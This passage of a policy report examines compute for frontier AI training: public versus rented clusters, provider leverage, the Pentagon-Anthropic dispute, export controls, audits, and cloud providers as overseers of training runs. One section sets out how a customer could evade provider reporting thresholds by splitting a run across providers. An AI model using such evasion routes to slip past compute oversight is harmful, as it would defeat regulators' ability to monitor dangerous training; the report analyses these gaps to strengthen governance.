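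A public laboratory's main practical advantage is security. The NNSA already vets staff and protects weapons designs across many sites, and a public laboratory could use official vetting and encryption without first negotiating a partnership. A private laboratory that tried to build all this alone would spend years on work that governments have done for decades. But US clearances normally require citizenship, which would exclude many of the researchers a frontier laboratory would want to hire.

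Security rules would also weaken public accountability. A legislature can question officials about a classified laboratory, but outside researchers could not easily check its models or safety claims. The NNSA's announcement of its cloud describes the benefits but not the capacity. A frontier laboratory under similar rules might tell the public even less than OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

A government with the only frontier model could use it for surveillance or to entrench its power. Absorbing rival projects would increase this risk, because no competitor would remain to expose mistakes and dissenting researchers would have nowhere else to work. Sharing control among allies would give each government some ability to object, but this would help only if the agreement gave them real power over the weights and the machines. A project led by the United States on American soil might not give its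 allies that power.

Public projects have a mixed record on speed. Lux opened a little over a year after it was announced, which is respectable for any data centre. Solstice still had no opening date more than a year after its announcement, and Paducah is not expected to be complete until 2031. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades, which is too long for a laboratory that wants to study the models of 2027.

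Even a fully public laboratory would buy most of its technology from the same few firms. Every running machine in the table at the start of this section uses accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, and the partnerships also give such firms a part in financing or operation. Public ownership would remove the risk that a cluster's owner ends the lease during a training run, but the laboratory would still rely on the vendors' firmware and have to wait for chips with the security features that SL5 requires.

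## What power does a commercial provider gain over the research it hosts?

A provider that runs a laboratory's machines can stop a training run, slow it, raise its cost or learn a lot about it. A good contract limits what the provider may do for its own reasons, but it helps little when a government orders the provider to act. In early 2026 the US government banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, until a court intervened. In June it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Neither measure appears to have interrupted a training run, but a similar measure could.

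### Five kinds of dependence

The best evidence comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Their information ends in September 2024, and the published report often does not identify which company wrote what.

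The most direct danger is that the provider can stop a training run by closing the laboratory's account or cutting the power. If the only checkpoints are in storage the provider has locked, the laboratory loses all its progress, which in the worked example could be about $700 million of chip time at $2 per hour. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend customers whose activity looks dangerous to others, and a safety laboratory testing whether its models can hack may fit that description.

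When chips are scarce, the provider also decides who gets them. FTC staff found that one cloud company had complained internally about a few large customers with steep discounts using a disproportionate share of its GPUs. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve start-ups that needed bursts of capacity but "can't commit to long term deals". A research body that wants a large cluster for 90 days has much the same problem. Reserving a block of chips protects a run already under way, but the laboratory still relies on the provider for replacements. If a fifth of the chips went to someone else, the 90-day run would take at least 112 days.

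Price matters most when a run takes longer than planned. Another 30 days on 161,000 H100s would cost $232 million at $2 per hour and $348 million at $3. A laboratory with a half-trained model can hardly refuse to pay. A long contract fixes the price, but the customer must then pay even if its plans change or a better chip comes out. In the partnerships the FTC studied, developers had to spend much of the provider's investment on the provider's own cloud. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon, for example, reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years.

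Technical lock-in builds up more gradually. Software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, works only on Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's Neuron tools work only on Amazon's. Changing clouds is also slow. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. OpenAI was doing other work in those months, so the figure overstates the effort, but no laboratory could fit such a move into a 90-day run, because it would have to rewrite software, convert its checkpoint and confirm that training behaved the same way on the new chips. At the time of the FTC's study, Google's TPUs were available only through Google's cloud, but Anthropic now leases them from Broadcom as well.

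What a provider learns about its customer can help it compete with that customer, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all train their own models. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for what AI infrastructure would need. Another received its partner's weekly revenue figures. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In one partnership, engineers working inside the other company were "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

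Most of this information came with investment or close collaboration. A research body that only rents machines doesn't have to share its accounts with the provider or give the provider's engineers access to its work. It still has to say how many chips it wants and when, and the provider can estimate the size and progress of a training run from its power use, even if all the data is encrypted.

### What competition authorities have done

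FTC staff listed concerns for further study, including access to computing, the cost of switching and the flow of sensitive information, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by a colleague, partly dissented (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) and became the agency's chairman days later. No enforcement action against the three partnerships appears to have followed.

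The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the same partnerships counted as mergers. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and it decided the same about Google's partnership with Anthropic that November and Microsoft's with OpenAI in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained outright control. The CMA did not decide whether a provider could use its position to harm a customer.

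A separate CMA investigation into cloud services concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well, partly because of technical barriers to switching and charges for moving data out. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider using its newer digital-market powers on Amazon and Microsoft. Easier switching would help a laboratory between projects, but not much during a training run, which would be over long before any authority ruled on a complaint.

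### How OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft

OpenAI's early arrangement was the strictest of the three partnerships. The table combines the FTC's account with the two companies' announcements in 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| May 2020 | Microsoft announces a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use |
| January 2023 | The companies reaffirm exclusivity for research, products and services to developers |
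| January 2025 | Microsoft keeps only a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI can go elsewhere if Microsoft declines |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up that right, and OpenAI commits to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services |

By August 2025, OpenAI had already used the new freedom to begin renting Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. It has since turned to Oracle for some of its largest sites.

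The change probably happened mainly because OpenAI had outgrown a single supplier. Press coverage from October 2024, cited by the FTC, reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to provide servers. Microsoft had less reason to insist on exclusivity if it could not meet demand, and it received a very large purchase commitment when it gave up its remaining right.

Even so, full release took more than six years, during which Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". A small research body could not offer $250 billion for better terms, so it should refuse exclusivity at the start, even if that means giving up a discount.

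### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Political pressure can also reach a laboratory through its provider. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on limiting military use of its models because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk. They also banned all defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

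Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply computing to Anthropic and services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the ban would have made each of them choose between its military contracts and one of its largest AI customers. It could have stopped a training run on any of their clusters even though neither the provider nor Anthropic wanted that.

The ban did not last, because on 26 March the federal judge in the California case ordered a return to the position before the dispute, effective a week later (Lin, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Anthropic's products by lawful means. At a hearing, she pressed the government on what she called a "secondary boycott" of contractors that dealt with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyer replied that the boycott issue was no longer part of the case.

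Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Associated Press, 2026). But the Pentagon had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its designation under the second in another court. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The table shows where each measure stood in late November 2026.

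| Measure | What it meant for a cloud company with Pentagon contracts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all business with Anthropic | It could not host Anthropic at all | Suspended in March; the government's lawyer said it was no longer in the case |
| Designation under a defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Limits on Anthropic's products in the military purchases that the statute covers | Overturned in August |
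| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | It may have to report any use of Anthropic's products in its government work, and stop using them in Pentagon work | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The surviving designation restricts the use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work but does not bar them from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Selling computing to Anthropic is a different activity, so Amazon can apparently keep hosting Claude's training as long as it does not use Claude in covered military work. The boundary is less clear for a contractor's general business functions, such as accounting. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects those to be decided case by case, according to its *Supply Chain Risk Designation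 Upheld* (2026).

The cloud companies' behaviour supports this reading. Anthropic's current contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began after the ban, as did its deal with SpaceX, another large military supplier. No provider appears to have said publicly that it considered cutting Anthropic off.

On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflicting decision in California make this one more likely than most.

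The appeals court's reasoning could also affect cloud companies. The majority did not require the Pentagon to show malice; it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to suspend service over unpaid bills might then count as a supply chain risk. If so, a dispute between a provider and the government could cause difficulties for every laboratory the provider hosts.

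Spreading work across several suppliers, as is usually advised, would also not have protected against the February ban. Anthropic had several suppliers, but the largest all sold to the Pentagon. To guard against this kind of order, a laboratory needs at least one provider with no important contracts with the government that issues it, which probably means a smaller company or a foreign one.

### A foreign laboratory and its provider's government

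A laboratory outside the United States that rents American machines depends on American law as well as on its provider. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how quickly that law can take effect. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers of the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

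The order also applied to foreigners working inside the United States. The government did not exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos until 26 June. A similar order could bar half the team at a research body with an international staff from its own model in the middle of a run.

Woodward and Rogoyski discuss access to finished models. No public case shows whether the same powers would apply to a foreign laboratory's training run on rented American chips. The June order already went beyond earlier practice, which generally did not treat a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

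The finished weights might be easier to control. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the computing in the worked example. A foreign laboratory that trained such a model in Virginia might have needed a licence to send its own weights home, depending on the country. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the law that authorised it remains in force.

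Using domestic machines removes only part of this dependence. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing used to develop and run frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects, about 70% of which had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The index's compilers concluded that a national data centre mostly shifts a country's dependence from American clouds to other American technology.

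A commercial provider can cut off a laboratory much faster than a chipmaker can. The provider can lock an account within minutes, while chips already installed keep working if their maker stops selling to the laboratory's country. The laboratory would lose spare parts and firmware updates, and eventually its place near the frontier, but it could finish its current training run.

China could restrict its companies' models in the same way. Europeans also worry about American control. After the June order, the French president warned that governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis and Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance. They doubt that small countries can build their own capacity for frontier training, and recommend that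 these countries keep lawfully obtained weights and enough domestic computing to run them. They estimate that this computing would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

### Dependence in the other direction

Providers also depend on the laboratories they host. By January 2025 Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. A provider that cut off its partner would damage its own investment and lose a huge customer. Documents seen by FTC staff show that some providers also feared falling behind. One wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked missing the chance to develop important technology. Another wanted to prevent a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

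The largest laboratories have real bargaining power, though less than the sums involved suggest. One provider calculated that if its partner could not pay, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. That assumption is safe only while chips are scarce, when the provider can easily replace a customer. In a glut, the customer has more bargaining power. A research body that rents 1,000 H100s has little influence in either case.

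Laboratories abroad benefit from a similar mutual dependence. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign users, so they have strong commercial reasons to keep serving those users. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June order showed a government can override those reasons.

A laboratory that owns its cluster doesn't depend on a commercial provider, but it still depends on chip makers and utilities. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a US think tank, an estimated 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026, and power is the tightest constraint on construction. Large sites can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling. Local utilities may be poorly defended against hackers. For example, Chinese state hackers had access to the network of a small electricity and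 water utility in Massachusetts for ten months.

The American Security Project describes fully fault-tolerant data centres that duplicate everything, including the AI chips. A training run can resume from a checkpoint when power returns, so it has less need for this duplication than a system that handles emergency calls. Duplicating the 80 MW version of the worked example would add about $1.9 billion to its cost and save perhaps a few days. Backup power for storage and cooling would be a better use of the money.

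### What a laboratory can do about it

Using several suppliers helps with shortages and prices, because the laboratory can take its next project elsewhere. It helps less with a run in progress, which normally has to stay on one site. It also gives attackers more places to try to steal the weights. If three sites each had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 5.9%.

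A standby contract avoids much of this problem. The second provider reserves machines, or promises them within a fixed number of days, but receives no weights unless the first provider fails. The laboratory pays for capacity it may never use, and has to inspect the second site in advance because it won't have time in an emergency.

Software that works on more than one kind of chip makes such a move possible. Anthropic trains on both Amazon's and Google's chips, so it has already done the work this requires. A small laboratory might do better to use only Nvidia's chips, which many providers rent out. It would still depend on Nvidia but could change providers without rewriting its code. Software soon stops working if nobody runs it, so in either case the laboratory should regularly train a small model on the alternative machines.

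The laboratory in the worked example needs at least 180 days' notice, to cover 90 days for training, 30 for faults and 60 for evaluation. The 90 days in Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI would be too short. The laboratory should also ask for the right to finish any run it has started and to extend it at the agreed price. The contract should limit suspensions to the affected machines where possible, and should describe the laboratory's hacking tests in advance so that the provider does not mistake them for an attack.

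These clauses bind the provider only as far as the law allows. A provider that obeys a government order will usually owe the laboratory nothing, and even generous compensation would not replace a cluster when chips are scarce. The laboratory can ask the provider to warn it immediately of any order, where that is legal, to preserve its data, and to let it retrieve its checkpoints.

A checkpoint stored elsewhere is the most useful protection because it works whatever the reason for the interruption. In a common set-up, a full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, since it includes the training algorithm's running averages as well as the weights. An ordinary 10-gigabit link could send it in about three hours. Sending it through the one-megabit cap of a high-security enclave would take three and a half years, so staff would have to carry it out on encrypted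 disks.

A daily copy would limit the loss in the worked example to about $7.7 million of chip time, and a weekly one to about $54 million. Because every copy needs guarding, a laboratory should keep only the latest one or two, in a vault that neither provider controls, and split the decryption key between two of its own staff elsewhere. The copy must also include the code, the settings and a record of which data the model has already seen, or the run may not resume properly. The laboratory can reliably test this only by restarting a small run from the vault on the standby provider's machines before the main run begins.

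## Who should check the facility, and who should check the training run?

A laboratory that rents a dedicated cluster has to rely on the provider's claims for much of its security, including the vetting of technicians and the separation of the management plane. An outside auditor could check these claims. There is more disagreement about whether the provider should also monitor what its customer trains and report it to a government. In early December 2026, US federal law did not appear to require either check for frontier training in general, although a new export rule had made data centres abroad responsible for knowing who their large customers are.

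### Four ways to enforce a security standard

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) looks for precedents in seven US compliance regimes for other dangerous or sensitive industries, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. It then sketches three regimes for AI developers and a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation. The ratings in the table come from this paper.

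| Model | Who runs it | Who has to comply | Who checks | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and hackers | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, the scheme that approves cloud services for US agencies | Developers that sell to the government | Accredited outside assessors | Medium | Medium |
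| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Developers that join | Outside auditors and a committee | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Nobody | Each developer, with optional government testing and vetting | Low | Low |

The government model is the most detailed. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and teams from the NSA or the US cybersecurity agency CISA would try to break in. Inspectors would visit sites and interview staff, and employees could report violations confidentially. But its standards would correspond to SL3 and SL4, so a laboratory could comply fully and still fall short of SL5.

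The duties would depend on the computing used in training. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would have to defend against states and accept regular audits. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need only baseline measures and a yearly audit. These thresholds are illustrative, but they show a weakness of counting FLOP. If Anthropic's account is right, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall in the lower tier. A laboratory that post-trained another developer's frontier model would hold a complete copy of the weights. It might also fall in the lower tier if the regulator counted only its own computing. A rule based on which weights a site holds would avoid this weakness.

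Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million for the worst violations, plus perhaps $5 million for each day the violation goes unfixed. Stopping the training run in the worked example costs about $7.7 million a day, so a laboratory that had to stop its run to fix a violation might prefer to pay the fine. Mitch and colleagues also suggest capping fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%, but a research body with nothing to sell would then pay almost nothing. The regulator's power to suspend training would therefore matter more than its fines.

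A regulator's power to halt a training run could also be abused. In a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, it would give the administration another means of pressure. The RAND design gives major enforcement decisions to a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. This gives laboratories some protection, but they would also need quick access to a court.

Federal authorisation has a gap that particularly affects training. Government agencies already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, which lets developers serve those agencies without applying the full set of controls to the internal systems where they build the models. The proposed regime would close this gap only for developers that want federal business, so a research body with no products would have no reason to apply.

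A consortium could draw on its members' technical knowledge, but it would struggle to punish them. The industry bodies that set security rules for the US power grid and for payment cards ultimately depend on government-authorised powers, according to Mitch and colleagues, and no AI body has such powers. Self-regulation with government help is closest to current US practice. It could give a laboratory useful services such as penetration tests, but a laboratory that did badly could ignore the results.

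The best choice of auditor depends on the attacker. For SL3, a laboratory and its provider can write an outside audit into their contract without waiting for a law. At SL4 and above, auditors need knowledge of state hacking methods and clearance to enter the most sensitive rooms, and governments are much better able to supply both.

### Standards an auditor could use now

An auditor needs requirements that a site can fail. The available documents differ widely in how well they meet this need.

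| Document | Use in an audit today | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Many audit firms already work with them | Written for other kinds of data centre |
| NIST SP 800-53, high baseline | Gives a detailed list of controls to test | Needs adapting to the fabric and the management plane |
| RAND's guide to SL3 | Gives 262 controls aimed at criminals and insiders | Does not aim to stop states |
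| NIST SP 800-239 draft | Helps an auditor decide which threats to ask about | Contains no pass mark |
| SL5 draft | Shows how far a site is from resisting a state | Some of the required hardware does not exist |

RAND's SL3 guide is probably the best basis for a private contract, because its requirements are specific and achievable. No scheme for accrediting auditors against it appears to exist, so the laboratory would have to judge the auditor's competence itself.

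An official standard may follow. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another by Tomlinson, who co-wrote the SP 800-239 draft, on a framework for an AI data-centre security standard. It also lists a University of Bristol talk on applying a British government assessment framework to an AI supercomputer. Operators of public machines can therefore start with a general national framework while they wait for a specialised one.

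FAI found no common vocabulary for the incidents auditors should look for, such as theft of weights, manipulation of a checkpoint or sabotage of a run. Two sites could therefore record the same incident differently, and an auditor comparing their reports might wrongly conclude that one was safer.

An audit also creates risks, because a thief who obtained its findings would know where to look. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, addresses the related problem of outsiders who test models. It recommends setting agreed levels of access and giving each tester only the access and data the test needs, so that security does not become an excuse for refusing scrutiny. A facility auditor could work under similar rules, inspecting a sample of access logs on site and taking away only the conclusions.

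### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute in the worked example. The Act does not tie "adequate" to any level on RAND's scale. The duty applies to models on the EU market, so a research body that never released its model might not be covered.

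The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These are roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. *Safety Security Framework*, a sample developer policy, makes SL3 the minimum and requires stronger security for models that pose greater risks. Neither the Act nor the code requires every developer to resist a top-priority state operation.

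California requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. This lets outsiders hold a company to its own description, but it does not set a required level of security. US federal proposals also focus mostly on reporting. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would make AI companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts disclose their vetting, access controls and protection against weight theft. They would have to confirm the information every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would cover only companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use such a company's models.

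Another proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, would require audits when AI systems help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These audits would bring outsiders closer to the training run, but neither bill had become law by early December.

### When laboratory and provider each hold half the controls

All three of RAND's compliance regimes place the duties on the developer. In a rented cluster, however, the provider may control the guards, the firmware and the management plane. The law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the NIST draft names the data-centre operator, its tenants and the model owners as responsible parties. If a thief copies a checkpoint through a badly protected server controller, each party could blame another.

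The laboratory should be responsible for protecting the weights as a whole, because it chose where to put them. The provider should be responsible for every control that only its staff can operate. Their contract can name one responsible party for each control and give the laboratory's auditor access to the provider's evidence. If the provider rents the building, the landlord has to accept the same terms.

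The weak points are likely to be where one party's responsibility ends and the other's begins. Separate audits of the laboratory and the provider could both find no problems even if neither covered the cable between them. An auditor could look for such gaps by following a single checkpoint from the accelerator's memory to storage, to a backup and to the destruction of the disk, asking at each stage who could read the file and who would notice if they did.

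If a law gives the laboratory 72 hours to report a breach but the provider discovers it first, the laboratory may not hear about it in time to do anything useful. The contract should require the provider to warn the laboratory within hours, even if the provider is still unsure what happened.

### The case for making providers overseers

Governments find it hard to check what AI developers tell them about their training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using compute providers as intermediaries, much as banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would have four roles:

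- As securers, they would protect the infrastructure that holds the models.
- As record keepers, they would keep data on who used how much computing.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare their declared work with what the machines appear to be doing.
- As enforcers, they would limit or refuse service to customers that broke the rules.

The proposal focuses on frontier models because they need so many chips. Only a few customers can rent tens of thousands of accelerators, so a provider could examine those customers closely and leave almost everyone else alone.

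Securing the site benefits both the customer and the public, and providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing. Verification and enforcement are harder to accept because they require a supplier to inspect its customers. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping these two roles separate. For example, a provider might find a discrepancy and report it to a regulator without deciding the penalty.

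### What a provider can observe

A provider could estimate from billing records alone, using the number of chips and the hours, that the customer in the worked example might have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate depends on the assumptions used. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s over 90 days, almost twice the 32,000 estimated earlier. They assume slightly lower utilisation, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

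Other measurements narrow down what the customer is doing:

| Source | What it suggests | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | The most computing the customer could have used | Whether the chips did one large job or many small ones |
| Power use | When the chips were busy | What they were calculating |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines worked together | What the messages contained |
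| Counters inside the chips | How many operations they performed | Which model the operations trained |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether outside machines may have taken part | Whether someone carried data in by hand |

Pretraining has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular ways and exchange little with the outside world. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software used measurements of such activity to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

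This result may not hold on a commercial cluster. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. A 5% error rate would mean 50 mistakes in 1,000 jobs, which is a lot if each mistake could lead to a report to the government. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, and that stage may look to a provider like an ordinary service answering customers.

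Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining measurements with questions to the customer. The provider would first verify who the customer is and ask what it plans to run. Software would compare the customer's answer with the activity on the machines, and staff would investigate if the two did not match or the comparison was inconclusive.

Without seeing the code and data, the provider couldn't tell which training examples the customer used, whether the customer had run a required safety test, how the model scored or whether the model was dangerous. For example, a safety laboratory training a deceptive model to study it could look exactly like a company training an ordinary model.

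### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 export rule

The US government nearly adopted part of this scheme. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for reports on foreign customers that used American clouds to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required providers and their foreign resellers to identify customers, monitor them and report to the government, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. An American laboratory training the same model would not have been reported, because the proposal covered foreign customers.

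President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the rule kept part of its legal basis, a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, still listed the rule as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed.

Policymakers then turned from reporting to export controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Renting out the chips remotely was still generally legal. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit power over these rentals. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill passed the House in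 January 2026, and the Senate had still not voted on it in November.

The department acted without it. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to a large amount of computing. The threshold is 12 million units of a US measure of chip performance, or about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The small research cluster priced earlier has more, at 1,000 H100s.

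Several features resemble the oversight that Heim and colleagues proposed:

- Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
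- The rule also covers a customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company, so using an intermediary does not avoid it.
- Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule has a different purpose, since it makes companies find out who a customer is and who it works for, but not whether its training run is safe. A British or American laboratory with no ties to a restricted country could train a very dangerous model without triggering the rule. The rule is open to comment until 19 January 2027 and may change.

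Chip companies have also begun to act as enforcers. Nvidia has said it will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A private supplier can thus impose conditions on data centres it does not own, and such a policy may bind a laboratory that has never dealt with the chipmaker.

### Ways around a provider's checks

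A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its work among several providers. If providers had to report any customer that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the laboratory in the worked example could train for 15 days with each of six providers in turn, using about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. Moving the checkpoint would take only hours each time, although restarting on unfamiliar machines would take longer.

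Heim and colleagues argue that providers should also measure the rate of computing. A customer using 161,000 H100s stands out even if it stays with a provider for only two weeks. But an alarm set at 100,000 H100s would miss a customer that used slightly fewer and finished its training run in about 146 days. To reliably catch runs split across providers, someone has to add up records from all of them. That central database would show which laboratories were training what and when, so it would need protection from spies.

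The November rule partly deals with splitting by adding together linked data centres that share work. Each provider would still have to learn that its customer was using the others.

Heim and colleagues want providers' duties to cover internal computing as well, so that a laboratory that owns its cluster cannot escape them by acting as its own provider. But that laboratory would be reporting on itself. Google and SpaceXAI both own large clusters and train their own models, so a scheme that relied only on outside providers would treat them more leniently than a small laboratory that rents. For the scheme to be fair, laboratories that own their clusters need an external inspector.

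Outside providers may not be neutral. Some invest in their customers and would lose money by reporting them, while others train competing models and could gain by interrupting a rival. Providers already have bargaining power over their customers, and they would have more if they could describe a suspension as a safety measure. A regulator should therefore decide whether to stop a run, except when the customer's programs are attacking other systems and the provider has to act at once.

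Providers, like their customers, may be suspected of wrongdoing. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November. If such allegations are true, asking the provider to check its customers achieves nothing, and somebody else has to check the provider.

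The remaining objection is privacy, because power and traffic records can reveal the size and progress of a run even without the customer's data. Heim and colleagues suggest telling customers exactly what the provider collects, how long it keeps the records and who may see them. This may not reassure a foreign laboratory if the records go to another country's government. The risk is smaller if the provider reports only that a run crossed an agreed threshold and releases the detailed records only under a legal order.

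### When secrecy blocks oversight

The measures that protect a laboratory from its provider also limit what the provider can verify. Confidential computing hides the code, data and weights, and an SL5 site's shielding and filtered power would hide fine details of the machines' activity. If the laboratory also runs the management plane, the provider loses access to the counters inside the chips.

The landlord still knows how much electricity the site buys, and an inspector can count the racks. This is enough to estimate the largest training run the site could have completed, but not to determine whether the laboratory ran a promised safety evaluation or avoided a forbidden dataset. A regulator may care more about those questions.

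Giving the overseer full access would defeat much of the purpose of the secure cluster, because a spy who took over that access would see everything too. With no oversight, the public would have to trust a laboratory whose work might be dangerous. The choice is easier for facts that can be stated briefly, such as the number of operations in a run or the result of one test.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

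Attestation, the signed statement that secure chips already produce about their code, offers a possible compromise. A laboratory could use it to prove limited facts about a run:

1. The laboratory and the regulator agree on the question, for example whether the run used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. They both examine a small program that counts the operations and reports only the answer.
3. The program runs beside the training software inside the protected hardware.
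4. The hardware signs the answer together with a fingerprint of the program, which the regulator compares with the version it approved.

A weight enclave capped at one megabit per second could send a 10-kilobyte statement in less than a tenth of a second, or staff could carry the statement out of the enclave by hand. The provider could relay the statement without learning anything else about the model. The same method could in principle prove that the laboratory had run an agreed evaluation and obtained a particular score.

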